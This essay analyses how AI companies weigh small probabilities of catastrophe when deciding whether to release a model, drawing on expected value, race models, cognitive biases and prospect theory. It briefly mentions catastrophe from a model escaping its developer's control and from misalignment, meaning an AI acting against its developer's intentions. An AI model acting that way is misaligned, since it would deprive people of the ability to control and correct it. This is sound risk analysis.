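# How AI developers are likely to weigh small probabilities of catastrophe

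## The decision a developer faces

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the most capable AI systems. Several times a year, each company decides whether to train a stronger system and whether to release one it already has. A release usually brings revenue and a lead over rivals, but it may also, with some small probability, cause a catastrophe, meaning mass deaths or the permanent loss of human control over AI. Most of that harm would fall on people outside the company. Economics and psychology both bear on how developers perceive this probability and how much it influences their decisions. No known experiment has tested how the leaders of an AI company make this choice, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from models of incentives, experiments on other people, studies of executives and officials, the history of older hazardous industries, and what developers themselves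 have said and done.

In the simplest case, a company has a finished model and must decide whether to release it now or test it for six more months. Releasing it now will earn $5 billion more, because a rival will have caught up by the later date. The company's safety staff think that releasing it now carries a probability p of catastrophe, which they put at 0.1%, and that the extra testing would remove the danger.

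Developers have more options than releasing a model or delaying it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists staged release to small groups of users, access through a controlled online service, and licences that forbid certain uses. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models one form of staged release for cyberattacks, in which a lab gives a new model to software defenders first and to everyone else later. The lab weighs the defenders' gain against what it loses by waiting. Giving defenders a head start works better than either immediate release or withholding the model, because both of those leave attackers and defenders equally equipped. But a head start helps only if someone can use it to build a defence, which is plausible for software flaws and much less so for a model that escapes its developer's control. For that danger, "release or delay" remains a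 fair first approximation of the choice.

### Belief, weight and action

A developer forms a belief about the probability of a catastrophe, gives that probability some weight in its decision, and then acts. An executive who thinks the probability is 0.1% but plans as though it were zero underweights the risk. Another may give the risk full weight and release anyway because a rival is about to release, and an outsider couldn't tell the two executives apart.

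Anthropic's conduct in 2026 illustrates how little an observer can infer about the weight a developer gives to a small probability of catastrophe. Its risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The company also had no plan to release an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. It did release Claude Fable 5.1, and put the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low rather than very low". These phrases express a belief about the probability, but "low" could mean 1% or 0.01%, and they don't show how much weight the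 company gives to that probability. The decision not to release the internal model is also hard to interpret, because a company may hold a model back if it is dangerous or if it costs too much to run.

### Whose loss

The usual measure of a gamble is its expected value, the sum of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the example of a financial instrument that has a 98% chance of earning $10 and a 2% chance of losing $1,000. It usually makes money, but its expected value is $9.80 minus $20, a loss of $10.20 per round.

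The answer also depends on whose losses the developer counts. The private loss is what the developer itself would lose in a catastrophe, and the social loss is what everyone would lose. Suppose the company in the example is worth $500 billion and a catastrophe would wipe it out. At a 0.1% probability, its expected private loss is $0.5 billion, a tenth of what it gains by releasing now. Suppose also that the catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage to the world, on the order of a year's global output. The expected social loss is then $100 billion. Even if the early release brought users another $50 billion of benefits, the expected social loss would exceed the combined gains to the company and its users. These figures are invented, but they show that private and social interests can conflict even when no one misjudges the risk and everyone agrees on the 0.1%.

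A catastrophe could also kill the executives, which makes their private loss larger than a bankruptcy, but it may still not be large enough to stop them. Katja Grace's *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022) describes a person who must either deploy the largest model to date or try to call off the project, and who sees a 1% chance that this model is the dangerous one. The person cares a great deal about the future of humanity, but not ten times as much as about their career. A 1% chance of losing that future therefore matters less to them than losing a tenth of their career, and calling off the project would damage the career by more than that. Their break-even probability, at which going ahead and holding back are equally attractive, is above 1%. If they also expect somebody else to deploy such a model anyway, they have even less reason to hold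 back.

Yudkowsky starts from nearly the opposite premise, that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world. He argues that even a ruthless company needs the world to exist to make a profit, so if the world is destroyed, "it will probably be by mistake". The two accounts can both be true, but they need different evidence. Grace describes a developer who knows the probability and risks other people's lives anyway, while Yudkowsky describes one who has the probability wrong and might decide differently with better information.

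### How small is small

A 0.1% probability of catastrophe means little unless we know what it covers. If each release carries a 0.1% risk, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 releases is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. At 1% per release, it would be about 63%. An industry of ten companies, each making three releases a year, would reach 100 releases in under four years.

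A developer who calls the next model's risk tiny may not disagree with a researcher who puts the total risk at 10% or more, as many do. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 specialists over repeated rounds. Even assuming that companies and governments take cost-effective precautions, the specialists gave five of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe.

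The total risk depends heavily on the assumption that the releases carry independent risks. If all 100 models rely on the same safety method, and the only danger is a 0.1% chance that the method is unsound and fails on all of them, the total stays at 0.1% no matter how many models are released. Real releases presumably fall between full independence and full dependence, and the risk per release may change as models get stronger.

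Counting risk by release may also be a mistake. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models how fast AI development should go, uses a hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per month given that none has happened yet. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year. The paper converts a total, H, into a probability with the formula 1 − e^(−H), which here gives roughly an 11% chance of catastrophe in that year. It divides the hazard into two kinds. State hazard comes from using an AI model of a given capability, and grows with every month of use. Training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows creates step hazard, which grows with each gain in capability.

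On this account, dividing one large advance into ten small releases does not change the total step hazard, and models already in use add state hazard even in a year with no releases. According to Axios, Anthropic kept its stronger model in-house without slowing its development broadly. Such a policy limits the state hazard from public use but does not reduce the step hazard of the next training run.

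People are not good at adding up small risks. *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Roy-Stang and Davies, 2025) describes an experiment that Maya Bar-Hillel published in 1973. Participants could bet on drawing a red marble at least once in seven tries from a bag with 10% red marbles, or on drawing red seven times running from a bag with 90% red marbles. The first bet wins 52% of the time and the second 48%, yet participants consistently preferred the second. They underestimated how quickly small chances accumulate. A developer who judges each release separately does not have to estimate the combined risk of its releases.

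### Hearing the odds and living with them

Experimenters distinguish two kinds of decision under risk. In a decision from description, someone tells the decision maker the possible outcomes and their probabilities. In a decision from experience, the decision maker has to infer the probabilities from past outcomes.

AI developers have both estimates from their safety staff and a run of past releases that ended without a catastrophe. That run is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If the true risk were 0.1% per release, a developer would still have about a 90% chance of making 100 releases without a catastrophe, so such a record barely helps distinguish a 0.1% risk from no risk. Similarly, Yudkowsky writes of his losing bet that "it looks like a steady winner" before the first loss, and a player has an even chance of going 34 rounds without one.

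Roy-Stang and Davies propose, but do not run, an experiment that would set expert predictions against historical data. Participants would hear that experts predict a 2% chance of project failure, but the data they see would contain no failures. This is close to a developer's actual position. The researchers would test whether warnings or training change how participants respond.

### Who has asked the question

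Yudkowsky's chapter is an early attempt to apply the psychology of judgment to catastrophes of this size. It covers about ten known biases, several of which affect the release decision at different points. One of them, overconfidence, affects the developer's estimate of the risk. Alpert and Raiffa asked people for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer, and the answer fell outside the range 42.6% of the time. Yudkowsky cites this study and concludes that when an expert says "a million to one" without accident data or a well-tested model, the true odds are probably nearer 20 to 1. That conversion is rough, but it is a reason to be wary of any safety case that rests on a very small probability.

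People can also underreact to the size of a potential loss and fail to act on a warning. In one study, people would pay only four times as much to remove a death risk from drinking water when the stated risk was 600 times higher. In another, 75% of people alone in a room reported smoke coming under the door, compared with 38% of groups of three. People who learn that a technology has greater benefits also tend to conclude that it has smaller risks, though the information doesn't support that. Yudkowsky admits that he did the same with AI. He expected more from it than from any other technology, and at first it gave him "not the least anxiety".

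A list like this does not settle which way a developer will err. People badly overestimate rare causes of death that newspapers often cover, and the same people refuse subsidised flood insurance because they cannot picture a flood they have not seen. Both errors come from judging an event by how easily examples come to mind. No AI catastrophe has ever happened, which should make one seem unlikely, but many films depict one, which should make it seem more likely. It is also unclear how far these errors persist in companies, which decide in groups and with a lot at stake. Yudkowsky holds that money and high stakes generally fail to remove them, but a study that Roy-Stang and Davies cite found that payment and discussion reduced one classic mistake, rating a detailed story as more likely than a plain statement it includes. Small payments cut the share of participants who made this mistake from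 58% to 33%, and letting people confer with two others brought it down to about 17%.

In 2008, when there were no experiments on existential risks, meaning risks to humanity's survival, Yudkowsky's chapter called for some. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) has since reported some, with 2,072 participants in all. In the first experiment, American volunteers recruited online divided an imaginary $100 million among projects against three independent disasters, any of which would end humanity. Humanity survives only if it escapes all three, so the chances of surviving each one multiply. If the chances for two of them are 4% and 40%, raising the 4% to 9% does more good than raising the 40% to 80%, because 9% of 40% (3.6%) is more than 4% of 80% (3.2%). Participants spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the disasters humanity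 was least likely to survive, even though they could see every probability. But they were dividing a safety budget and had nothing to gain from taking a risk, so the result is weak evidence of how they would treat a profitable release.

Roy-Stang and Davies address AI developers more directly. Out of more than 200 biases that psychologists have described, they discuss about twenty that might affect AI developers, policymakers and the public. They drew candidates from Yudkowsky's chapter, reviews of research on project management and organisational change, and a general online list. They kept those that seemed relevant to catastrophic AI risk and dropped those with weak evidence or no convincing AI example. This is a reasonable way to generate hypotheses, but it doesn't show how common any of the biases is inside an AI company, because they selected biases they judged to be relevant. They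 sketch tests for most of the biases but did not run any.

Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that in a race to build powerful AI, the company that moves fastest is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger. Trout compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. The argument holds even if developers judge the risk correctly on average, because the most optimistic of them acts first. Trout notes that companies would soon learn to correct for this if accidents were frequent, but rare catastrophes give them no chance to. Trout adds that founders of technology startups are known for optimism and a taste for risk, and that venture capital rewards both. These are inferences from research on other industries, and Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though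 it did not fund the research.

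## What risk a self-interested developer would rationally accept

A developer can estimate a risk correctly, give it full weight, and still go ahead when the probability of catastrophe is higher than the public would accept. The highest probability the developer would accept depends on what it stands to gain and lose.

Call the gain from going ahead G, the loss in a catastrophe L, and the probability of catastrophe p. Going ahead brings G with probability 1 − p and costs L with probability p. Holding back brings nothing and costs nothing. The two choices are equally attractive when (1 − p)G = pL, and solving for p gives the break-even probability:

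p* = G/(G + L)

A developer that cares only about expected value goes ahead whenever p is below p*.

Katja Grace's example for AI Impacts was a person who faces a 1% risk and values humanity's future at less than ten times their career. In the limiting case of exactly ten careers, G is 1, L is 10, and the break-even probability p* is 1/11, or about 9%, so a 1% risk is well worth taking. If the loss to everyone is 5,000 times larger, or 50,000 careers, p* falls to 0.002%, and the same 1% risk is 500 times too high. When L is much larger than G, p* is roughly G/L, so a loss a thousand times larger makes p* about a thousand times smaller.

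The company in the earlier example gains $5 billion by releasing now and would lose its whole value, $500 billion, in a catastrophe. Counting only its own gains and losses, it breaks even if the probability of catastrophe is 5/505, or about 1%. If it also counted the full $100 trillion of damage and $50 billion of benefits to users, it would break even at 0.055%. Its safety staff's estimate of 0.1% lies between the two, so releasing now would on average benefit the company but leave the world worse off.

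People who set such thresholds openly have chosen very different ones. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, recounts that Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime American atomic bomb project, said he would stop if the chance of the explosion destroying the Earth was above about three in a million. By the formula, that threshold implies a loss about 330,000 times the gain. By contrast, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed capping the existential risk each company creates, with 1% a month as an example. Three companies at that cap for a year would together run a risk of about 30%. The cap is no tighter than the invented company's private threshold, though it looks strict next to the 75% risk from unrestrained development in the group's worked example.

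### What shrinks the private loss

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. A company whose assets can't cover the harm it causes is called judgment-proof. The $500 billion in the example already reflects this limit, since the company loses everything whether the damage is $500 billion or $100 trillion. A smaller company has less to lose, so one worth $5 billion, with the same $5 billion to gain, would break even at a 50% chance of catastrophe.

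Trout asked whether AI developers would be judgment-proof against a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that any company can insure. On mid-2025 finances, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly would not be, because each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Many start-ups probably would be. OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to raise the money if their investors did not lose confidence. But $20 billion is only 0.02% of the damage in the example, and every company is judgment-proof against a catastrophe on that scale.

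Trout doubts that this is the main problem. The standard theory assumes that a company cares only about its current assets, not about future profits or anything that money does not measure. Trout guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against an accident. For a start-up burning through its investors' money, falling behind is a more immediate threat to survival than a rare disaster.

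A company may also expect the government to rescue it, which Trout calls charity hazard. The rescue could be a bailout, emergency services, relief for victims, or generous loans and contracts afterwards. If a rescue preserved half the company's value, the break-even probability in the example would double to about 2%. Governments increasingly treat AI as critical to security and the economy, which makes a rescue more plausible. But a disaster might provoke a regulatory backlash, and a company that expects one has more to lose. In a brief look at the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, Trout found little lasting government charity, though the companies relied on public emergency services.

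The belief that a rival would cause the same harm anyway can matter much more. Suppose the developer thinks that if it holds back, a rival will release a model with the same hidden flaw with probability q. Holding back then prevents only a fraction 1 − q of the expected loss, so the break-even probability becomes G/(G + (1 − q)L). At q = 90%, the company's break-even probability rises from 1% to 9%. If it were certain that the rival would release such a model, it would accept any risk short of certain disaster.

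This reasoning holds only if both models share the same danger. If each could fail separately, a rival's release would add to the risk instead of replacing it. Holding back would still remove nearly all the risk from the developer's own model, so the break-even probability would stay close to 1%. A developer who says "someone else will do it" therefore needs to show that the other release would be just as dangerous and that its own would add no further risk.

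### How much risk the benefits could justify

AI might also make everyone much richer, and a developer could argue that this justifies some risk to everyone's life. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) calculates how much risk a planner who counts every person equally would accept. He starts from an estimate that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year.

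In the simplest version, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year and adds a 1% chance of human extinction for each year of use. The planner should keep using it until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, where ten is the growth rate divided by the risk. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the risk eventually outweighs the growth. How soon this happens depends on how fast the value of extra income declines, which economists measure with a coefficient, γ.

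If γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. The value of a year of life then rises slowly, reaching the planner's stopping point of ten years' consumption only after living standards increase 55-fold. That takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% risk. The result for γ = 1 is also sensitive to the annual risk. If that risk is 2% instead of 1%, the stopping point falls to five years' consumption, below today's value of six, so the planner never starts.

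A fuller version treats extinction as a single gamble taken when AI arrives. The table shows the largest risk the planner would accept in return for faster growth or an immediate jump to unlimited income, with and without medical advances that halve the death rate.

| Decline in the value of extra income | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited income | Unlimited income, death rate halved |
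|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Fastest (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

In the second row, unlimited income justifies so little risk because well-being has a ceiling when γ is 2. On Jones's scale the ceiling is 7, and an average American is already at 6. Risking 6 to reach 7 is worthwhile only if the chance of extinction is below one in seven, or 14%. Ordinary growth would eventually bring part of that improvement without the risk, which halves the acceptable chance to about 7%. The ceiling doesn't limit the gain from longer lives, so halving the death rate justifies far more risk than any amount of income does.

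*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds a similar divide when the danger builds up gradually. With a coefficient of 1.5 and AI-driven growth of 30%, its planner accepts a long-run extinction hazard of only about 0.009%. At a coefficient of 1 or below, the planner accepts a much higher hazard.

In Jones's model, everyone gains and loses alike, so population size cancels out, and an average person who cared only about themselves would make the same choice as the planner. A rich person should be more cautious. With γ at 2, someone who consumes ten times the American average values a year of life at 69 years of their own consumption. For 10% growth, they should accept at most a 0.14% annual risk of death, compared with about 1.7% for the average person. If AI executives take larger risks than this, a desire for consumption explains their choices poorly. They may care more about winning, or about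 what a rival would do with the technology.

Unlike the release example, the model doesn't include the option of waiting until the risk is lower. Jones acknowledges this, and also that the model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and modeling it that way would lower every figure in the table.

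### Races between developers

A developer's gain from going ahead depends on what its rivals do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. At e = 1, a team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster.

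When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to the team, so its expected gain is seε/μ. But it would have won one race in n anyway, and the cut adds a risk of ε in those races, for an expected loss of ε/n. No team gains by changing its safety when the two are equal, which gives a safety level of μ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller. When safety is below 1, doubling the number of teams halves it.

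Knowing more about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. With two teams, μ = 2 and full enmity, the formulas give no risk when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, 33% when each team knows only its own, and 42% when every team knows them all. With five teams the figures are 60%, 67% and 67%. A team that knows its rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead, and when all capabilities are known, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, e. Adding teams can lower the risk when skill matters far more than cutting safety and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. At μ = 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%.

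These high figures depend on full enmity. If e is 0.1, so that a disaster is ten times as bad as losing, the risk with two teams and full information drops from 42% to about 5%. The model does not estimate real-world risk, but it shows that the risk depends heavily on how bad developers think a rival's victory would be.

It also assumes that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, with a parameter called decisiveness that sets how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. In this model, public information leads rivals who learn they are far apart to compete less, but it leads rivals who learn they are close to cut safety drastically. The second effect outweighs the first only when small leads decide the race. Otherwise, public information is safer than private information.

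They illustrate this with Cold War history. In the late 1950s the United States wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and built its own quickly. By the time it discovered the error in 1961, it had 40 missiles to the Soviets' four. Sputnik, by contrast, publicly revealed a close race in space, and the United States hurried to catch up. These cases show that both patterns can occur, but they are weak evidence about companies because they involve states and were chosen to illustrate a theory.

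Polborn instead assumes that every player ends up with a usable technology, and that looser restrictions make it stronger. Catastrophe occurs if the least restricted technology crosses an unknown threshold. A player who is stricter than the loosest rival therefore gives up strength without making anyone safer, and does better by loosening to match. In equilibrium, all players choose the same level of restriction, and which levels can last depends only on the preferences of the player who values winning most. If a small advantage is decisive enough, everyone drops all restrictions, even if they all fear catastrophe far more than they value winning.

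Polborn also finds that two rivals can be more dangerous than many, because when there are many, one developer slightly loosening its safety standards rarely changes who wins. But in a later model, from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and adding firms increases both spending on speed and the risk of doom. It's therefore unclear from these models whether five developers are more dangerous than two, but in both, competition is more dangerous than a single developer.

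In the 2026 model, when the number of firms exceeds a certain threshold, they keep racing even though reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. Tan's *The Suicide Region* describes a similar puzzle among states. The United States and China are speeding up while acknowledging that AI could fail catastrophically, even though standard investment theory predicts that great uncertainty makes investors wait.

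*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares three racing labs with the same labs under a common rule that serves their joint interest. The racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the risk is about 4%. The rule is based only on the labs' interests, not those of anyone outside them, so the labs would choose this slower pace for their own sake if they could bind one another to it.

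Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project's scenario, then set the strength of competition so that the labs would choose to race at that speed. The model therefore cannot show that labs will race, but it helps explain such a race if one occurs. At racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083. If a lab were only impatient and counted only its own share of the danger, it would forgo that month of delay only if the reduction were less than 0.0075, so the prize for beating rivals must account for the rest of the difference.

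*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tests whether people behave as race models predict. Its 338 participants chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices paid more but raised the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Participants did not choose safe development more often when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. They were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had chosen it, and when they were behind.

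The experiment supports the idea that people react to rivals, but the researchers had not planned the analyses of rivalry in advance, so that finding needs to be replicated. The experiment also can't show how people treat a danger they impose on others, because the setback affected only the player who had taken the risk.

### Who goes first

So far we have assumed that every developer knows the true probability of catastrophe. In practice each has only an estimate, and, as Trout argues, the most optimistic developer tends to go first.

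Suppose the true risk of a release is 1%, and every developer would hold back if it believed the risk was above a third of a percent. Their estimates are honest but noisy, with about two-thirds of them within a factor of three of the truth. A single developer has a 16% chance of estimating the risk low enough to go ahead. The chance that at least one does so rises to 58% with five developers and 82% with ten, even though each developer's judgment is as good as before. The developer with the lowest estimate in effect decides for everyone, and the lowest of five estimates will typically be around 0.3%.

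This is the winner's curse, which Trout applies to AI. A bidder who overpays at an auction loses their own money, but a developer who underestimates the risk of a catastrophe imposes most of the harm on others. The problem remains even when developers mean well. Trout also cites the unilateralist's curse, a term from Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg. If many well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone, the chance that somebody takes a harmful action by mistake grows with their number. Trout imagines an idealistic founder who believes they have made superhuman AI safe, dismisses the few outsiders who can see the work, and releases the AI.

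Selection also makes Polborn's result more worrying. A developer who badly underestimates the danger behaves much like one who cares unusually strongly about winning, so the player who sets the level of safety for everyone may be wrong about the danger. Any general optimism among founders would lower all their risk estimates further.

The strength of the effect depends on why estimates differ. If developers rely on the same tests and the same theory, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the lowest estimate will be close to the rest. But the estimates could all be too low if the shared theory is wrong. Polborn gives the example of an early hydrogen bomb that exploded with two and a half times the calculated force because its designers had misjudged one ingredient of the fuel. Where estimates differ independently, a developer can correct for selection by asking why better-informed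 rivals have held back. But rivals may be waiting for chips or customers, so their delay is weak evidence of danger.

### Whether cooperation can hold

Every race model above depends on the payoffs it assumes, and developers can change some of those payoffs. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argue this in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which they wrote while at OpenAI. They accept that competition can lead companies to spend too little on safety, but treat this as a collective action problem in which each company might prefer that all of them be careful, yet hesitate to be careful alone. Companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other, gain a lot if all are careful, lose little if a rival cheats, gain little by cheating, and share the damage if everyone cheats.

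Suppose two companies each get a payoff of 6 if both are careful and 2 if both rush. If only one rushes, it gets 5 and the careful one gets 0. A company then does better by being careful if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to be careful. That threshold would fall to one-half if a company that was careful alone got 1 instead of 0. But if a company that rushed alone got 7 instead of 5, rushing would be better whatever the other company did.

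The risk a developer would accept therefore depends greatly on how valuable it is to be first. Askell and colleagues doubt that the advantage is always large. A company that enters later can learn from the leader's research, see what customers want, and face clearer regulation. AI development may also have no finish line, though companies would still have a reason to hurry to stay ahead, especially when the gap between them is small. The assumption that companies seek only profit is a worst case, because the people in them also care what their products do. Askell and colleagues warn that treating companies as if they seek only profit can be self-fulfilling.

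The paper suggests making cooperation easier by correcting false beliefs about AI development, working together on shared research and engineering problems, opening more of the work to oversight, and rewarding companies that meet safety standards. Oversight matters in the two-company example because it gives each company a reason to trust the other besides a promise.

The philosopher Toby Ord goes further in *AI races*, an unpublished paper. He argues that a race to the bottom on safety is unlikely because every party has better options, such as drawing lots to decide who drops out or enforcing an agreement to publish safety research. But a better option for everyone is not enough to prevent a race. The labs in Gan's model would also all prefer a slower pace, and they race because none can hold the others to it.

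Models also differ on what one lab can achieve by itself. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a lab that credibly commits to a slower and safer approach leads its rivals to slow down too, which can leave them all better off. Gan finds that rivals slow down only partway in response, so one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds every lab. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, and in Gan's model each lab still gains as much from going faster as it did before.

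## Experiments in which people are told the probability

The models so far assume that developers take each probability at face value, so that a 0.1% chance of catastrophe has a tenth of the influence of a 1% chance. People in experiments do not choose that way. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, is the best-known account of how they choose. It can predict that developers will be much more cautious about a release than their expected gains and losses would justify. But that prediction depends mostly on how people treat probabilities close to zero, and experiments on this have produced conflicting results.

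### Gains, losses and decision weights

In prospect theory, people judge an outcome by how far it lies above or below a reference point, often what they have now. They tend to accept a sure gain but gamble to avoid a sure loss, so moving the reference point can reverse a choice without changing any outcome. *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985) describes Tversky and Kahneman's example of a disease that threatens to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and another with a one-third chance of saving all 600. Among college students, 72% preferred to save the 200. A second group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, with 400 people dying under the first, and a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would under the second. In this group,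 78% preferred the gamble. Physicians answered much as the students did.

People also weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size, which Kahneman and Tversky call loss aversion. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) asked 25 graduate students how large a possible win they would need to accept an even chance of losing a given amount. The median answer was $61 for a possible loss of $25 and $202 for a possible loss of $100.

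The rest of the theory concerns probability. In one problem from the 1979 paper, 72% of participants preferred a 0.1% chance of winning 5,000 Israeli pounds to a sure gain of 5. When the amounts were losses, 83% preferred a sure loss of 5 to a 0.1% chance of losing 5,000. In both cases the gamble's average outcome equals the sure amount, so most people chose as if the 0.1% were larger than it was. The same habit could lead a person to buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

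People also give extra weight to certainty, even when they are professionals. Tversky and Kahneman offered 156 money managers a choice between a sure $25,000 and a bet on the next day's Dow Jones index. The bet paid $25,000 if the index fell or rose by less than 30 points, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and $75,000 if it rose by more than 35. Of the managers, 68% chose the sure amount. Tversky and Kahneman then removed the $25,000 that both options paid when the index fell or rose by less than 30 points. This shouldn't affect the choice, because both options lose the same amount in the same circumstances. But neither option was now certain to pay, and 77% chose the one that could pay $75,000.

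To measure these effects, Tversky and Kahneman had the 25 graduate students spend three hours choosing between gambles and sure amounts. They then fitted two formulas to each student's choices. One gives the value of a gain or loss x, and with the median parameters it is:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

The exponent makes each extra dollar count for slightly less than the one before, and the 2.25 represents loss aversion. The other formula turns a probability p into a decision weight, which is the influence the probability has on the choice:

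w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

The median c was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. For a 1% chance of a loss, p^c is 0.0417 and (1 − p)^c is 0.9931. Their sum, raised to the power 1/0.69, is 1.051, so the weight is 0.0417/1.051, or about 4%. A 0.1% chance gets a weight of 0.84%, more than eight times the stated probability. Cutting a risk tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, therefore reduces its weight less than fivefold.

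The 1992 version of the theory assigns these weights cumulatively, starting from the worst outcome. Suppose a release carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and a 1% chance of a lesser accident. The catastrophe gets a weight of 0.84%. The combined 1.1% chance of either outcome gets a weight of 4.2%, and subtracting the catastrophe's 0.84% leaves about 3.4% for the accident. The catastrophe's weight is therefore about eight times its probability, while the accident's is about 3.4 times.

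Because people give certainty extra weight, they also value removing a risk more than reducing it. Slovic and colleagues asked students about a vaccine that would lower their risk of a disease from 20% to 10%. The share who said they would get vaccinated was 40% when they were told that the vaccine protected half of those who took it, and 57% when they were told that it gave complete protection against one of two equally common strains. A developer might likewise prefer a safeguard that eliminates one danger to one that does as much good by making several dangers less likely.

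### A release decision worked through

The company in the earlier example would lose 100 times as much in a catastrophe as it would gain by releasing now. In expected value, releasing now therefore breaks even when the probability of catastrophe is about 1%, well above the safety staff's estimate of 0.1%.

Suppose that the company's leaders choose as the median student did, and that their reference point is the company's present position. The gain has a value of 1, and its 99.9% probability gets a weight of 97.7%, so it contributes 0.98. The loss has a value of −2.25 × 100^0.88, or about −129.5, and its probability gets a weight of 0.84%, so it contributes −1.09. The total is negative, so the leaders hold back. Their break-even probability of loss is about 0.09%, less than a tenth of what it would be if they maximized expected value.

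Most of this caution comes from the weight on the small probability. Loss aversion more than doubles the loss, but the exponent first shrinks it from 100 to 57.5, so the two effects nearly cancel out. If the leaders used the stated probabilities without weighting them, they would break even at about 0.8%.

The result changes if the leaders already think of the lead over their rivals as theirs. A successful release then only brings them up to their reference point. Holding back is a loss of 1, and a catastrophe is a loss of 101, because they lose the lead as well as the company. Loss aversion multiplies both losses by 2.25, so it no longer affects the choice. The leaders go ahead as long as the weight on the catastrophe is below 1/101^0.88, or about 1.7%, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.3%.

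| Reference point | Break-even, probabilities at face value | Break-even, small probabilities overweighted |
|---|---|---|
| The company's present position | 0.8% | 0.09% |
| A lead the leaders regard as theirs | 1.7% | 0.3% |

At the staff's estimate of 0.1%, whether the same leaders held back or released would depend on which of the two reference points they used. If they regarded the lead as theirs but took probabilities at face value, they would accept more risk than a developer who cared only about expected value.

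Prospect theory doesn't specify which reference point AI developers would use. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that they have no formal theory of how people frame a choice. A company that has announced a launch date, or has just watched a rival release a better model, may well see delay as a loss. In the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players who were behind chose unsafe development more often, which fits this idea. But players who are behind also need to move faster to win, whatever their reference point.

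### Insuring against unlikely losses

For leaders who regard the lead as theirs, delaying a release is like buying insurance, because they accept a small, certain loss to remove a small chance of a much larger one. Experimenters have studied such choices since the 1970s, and these studies are the closest laboratory test of the 0.3% figure.

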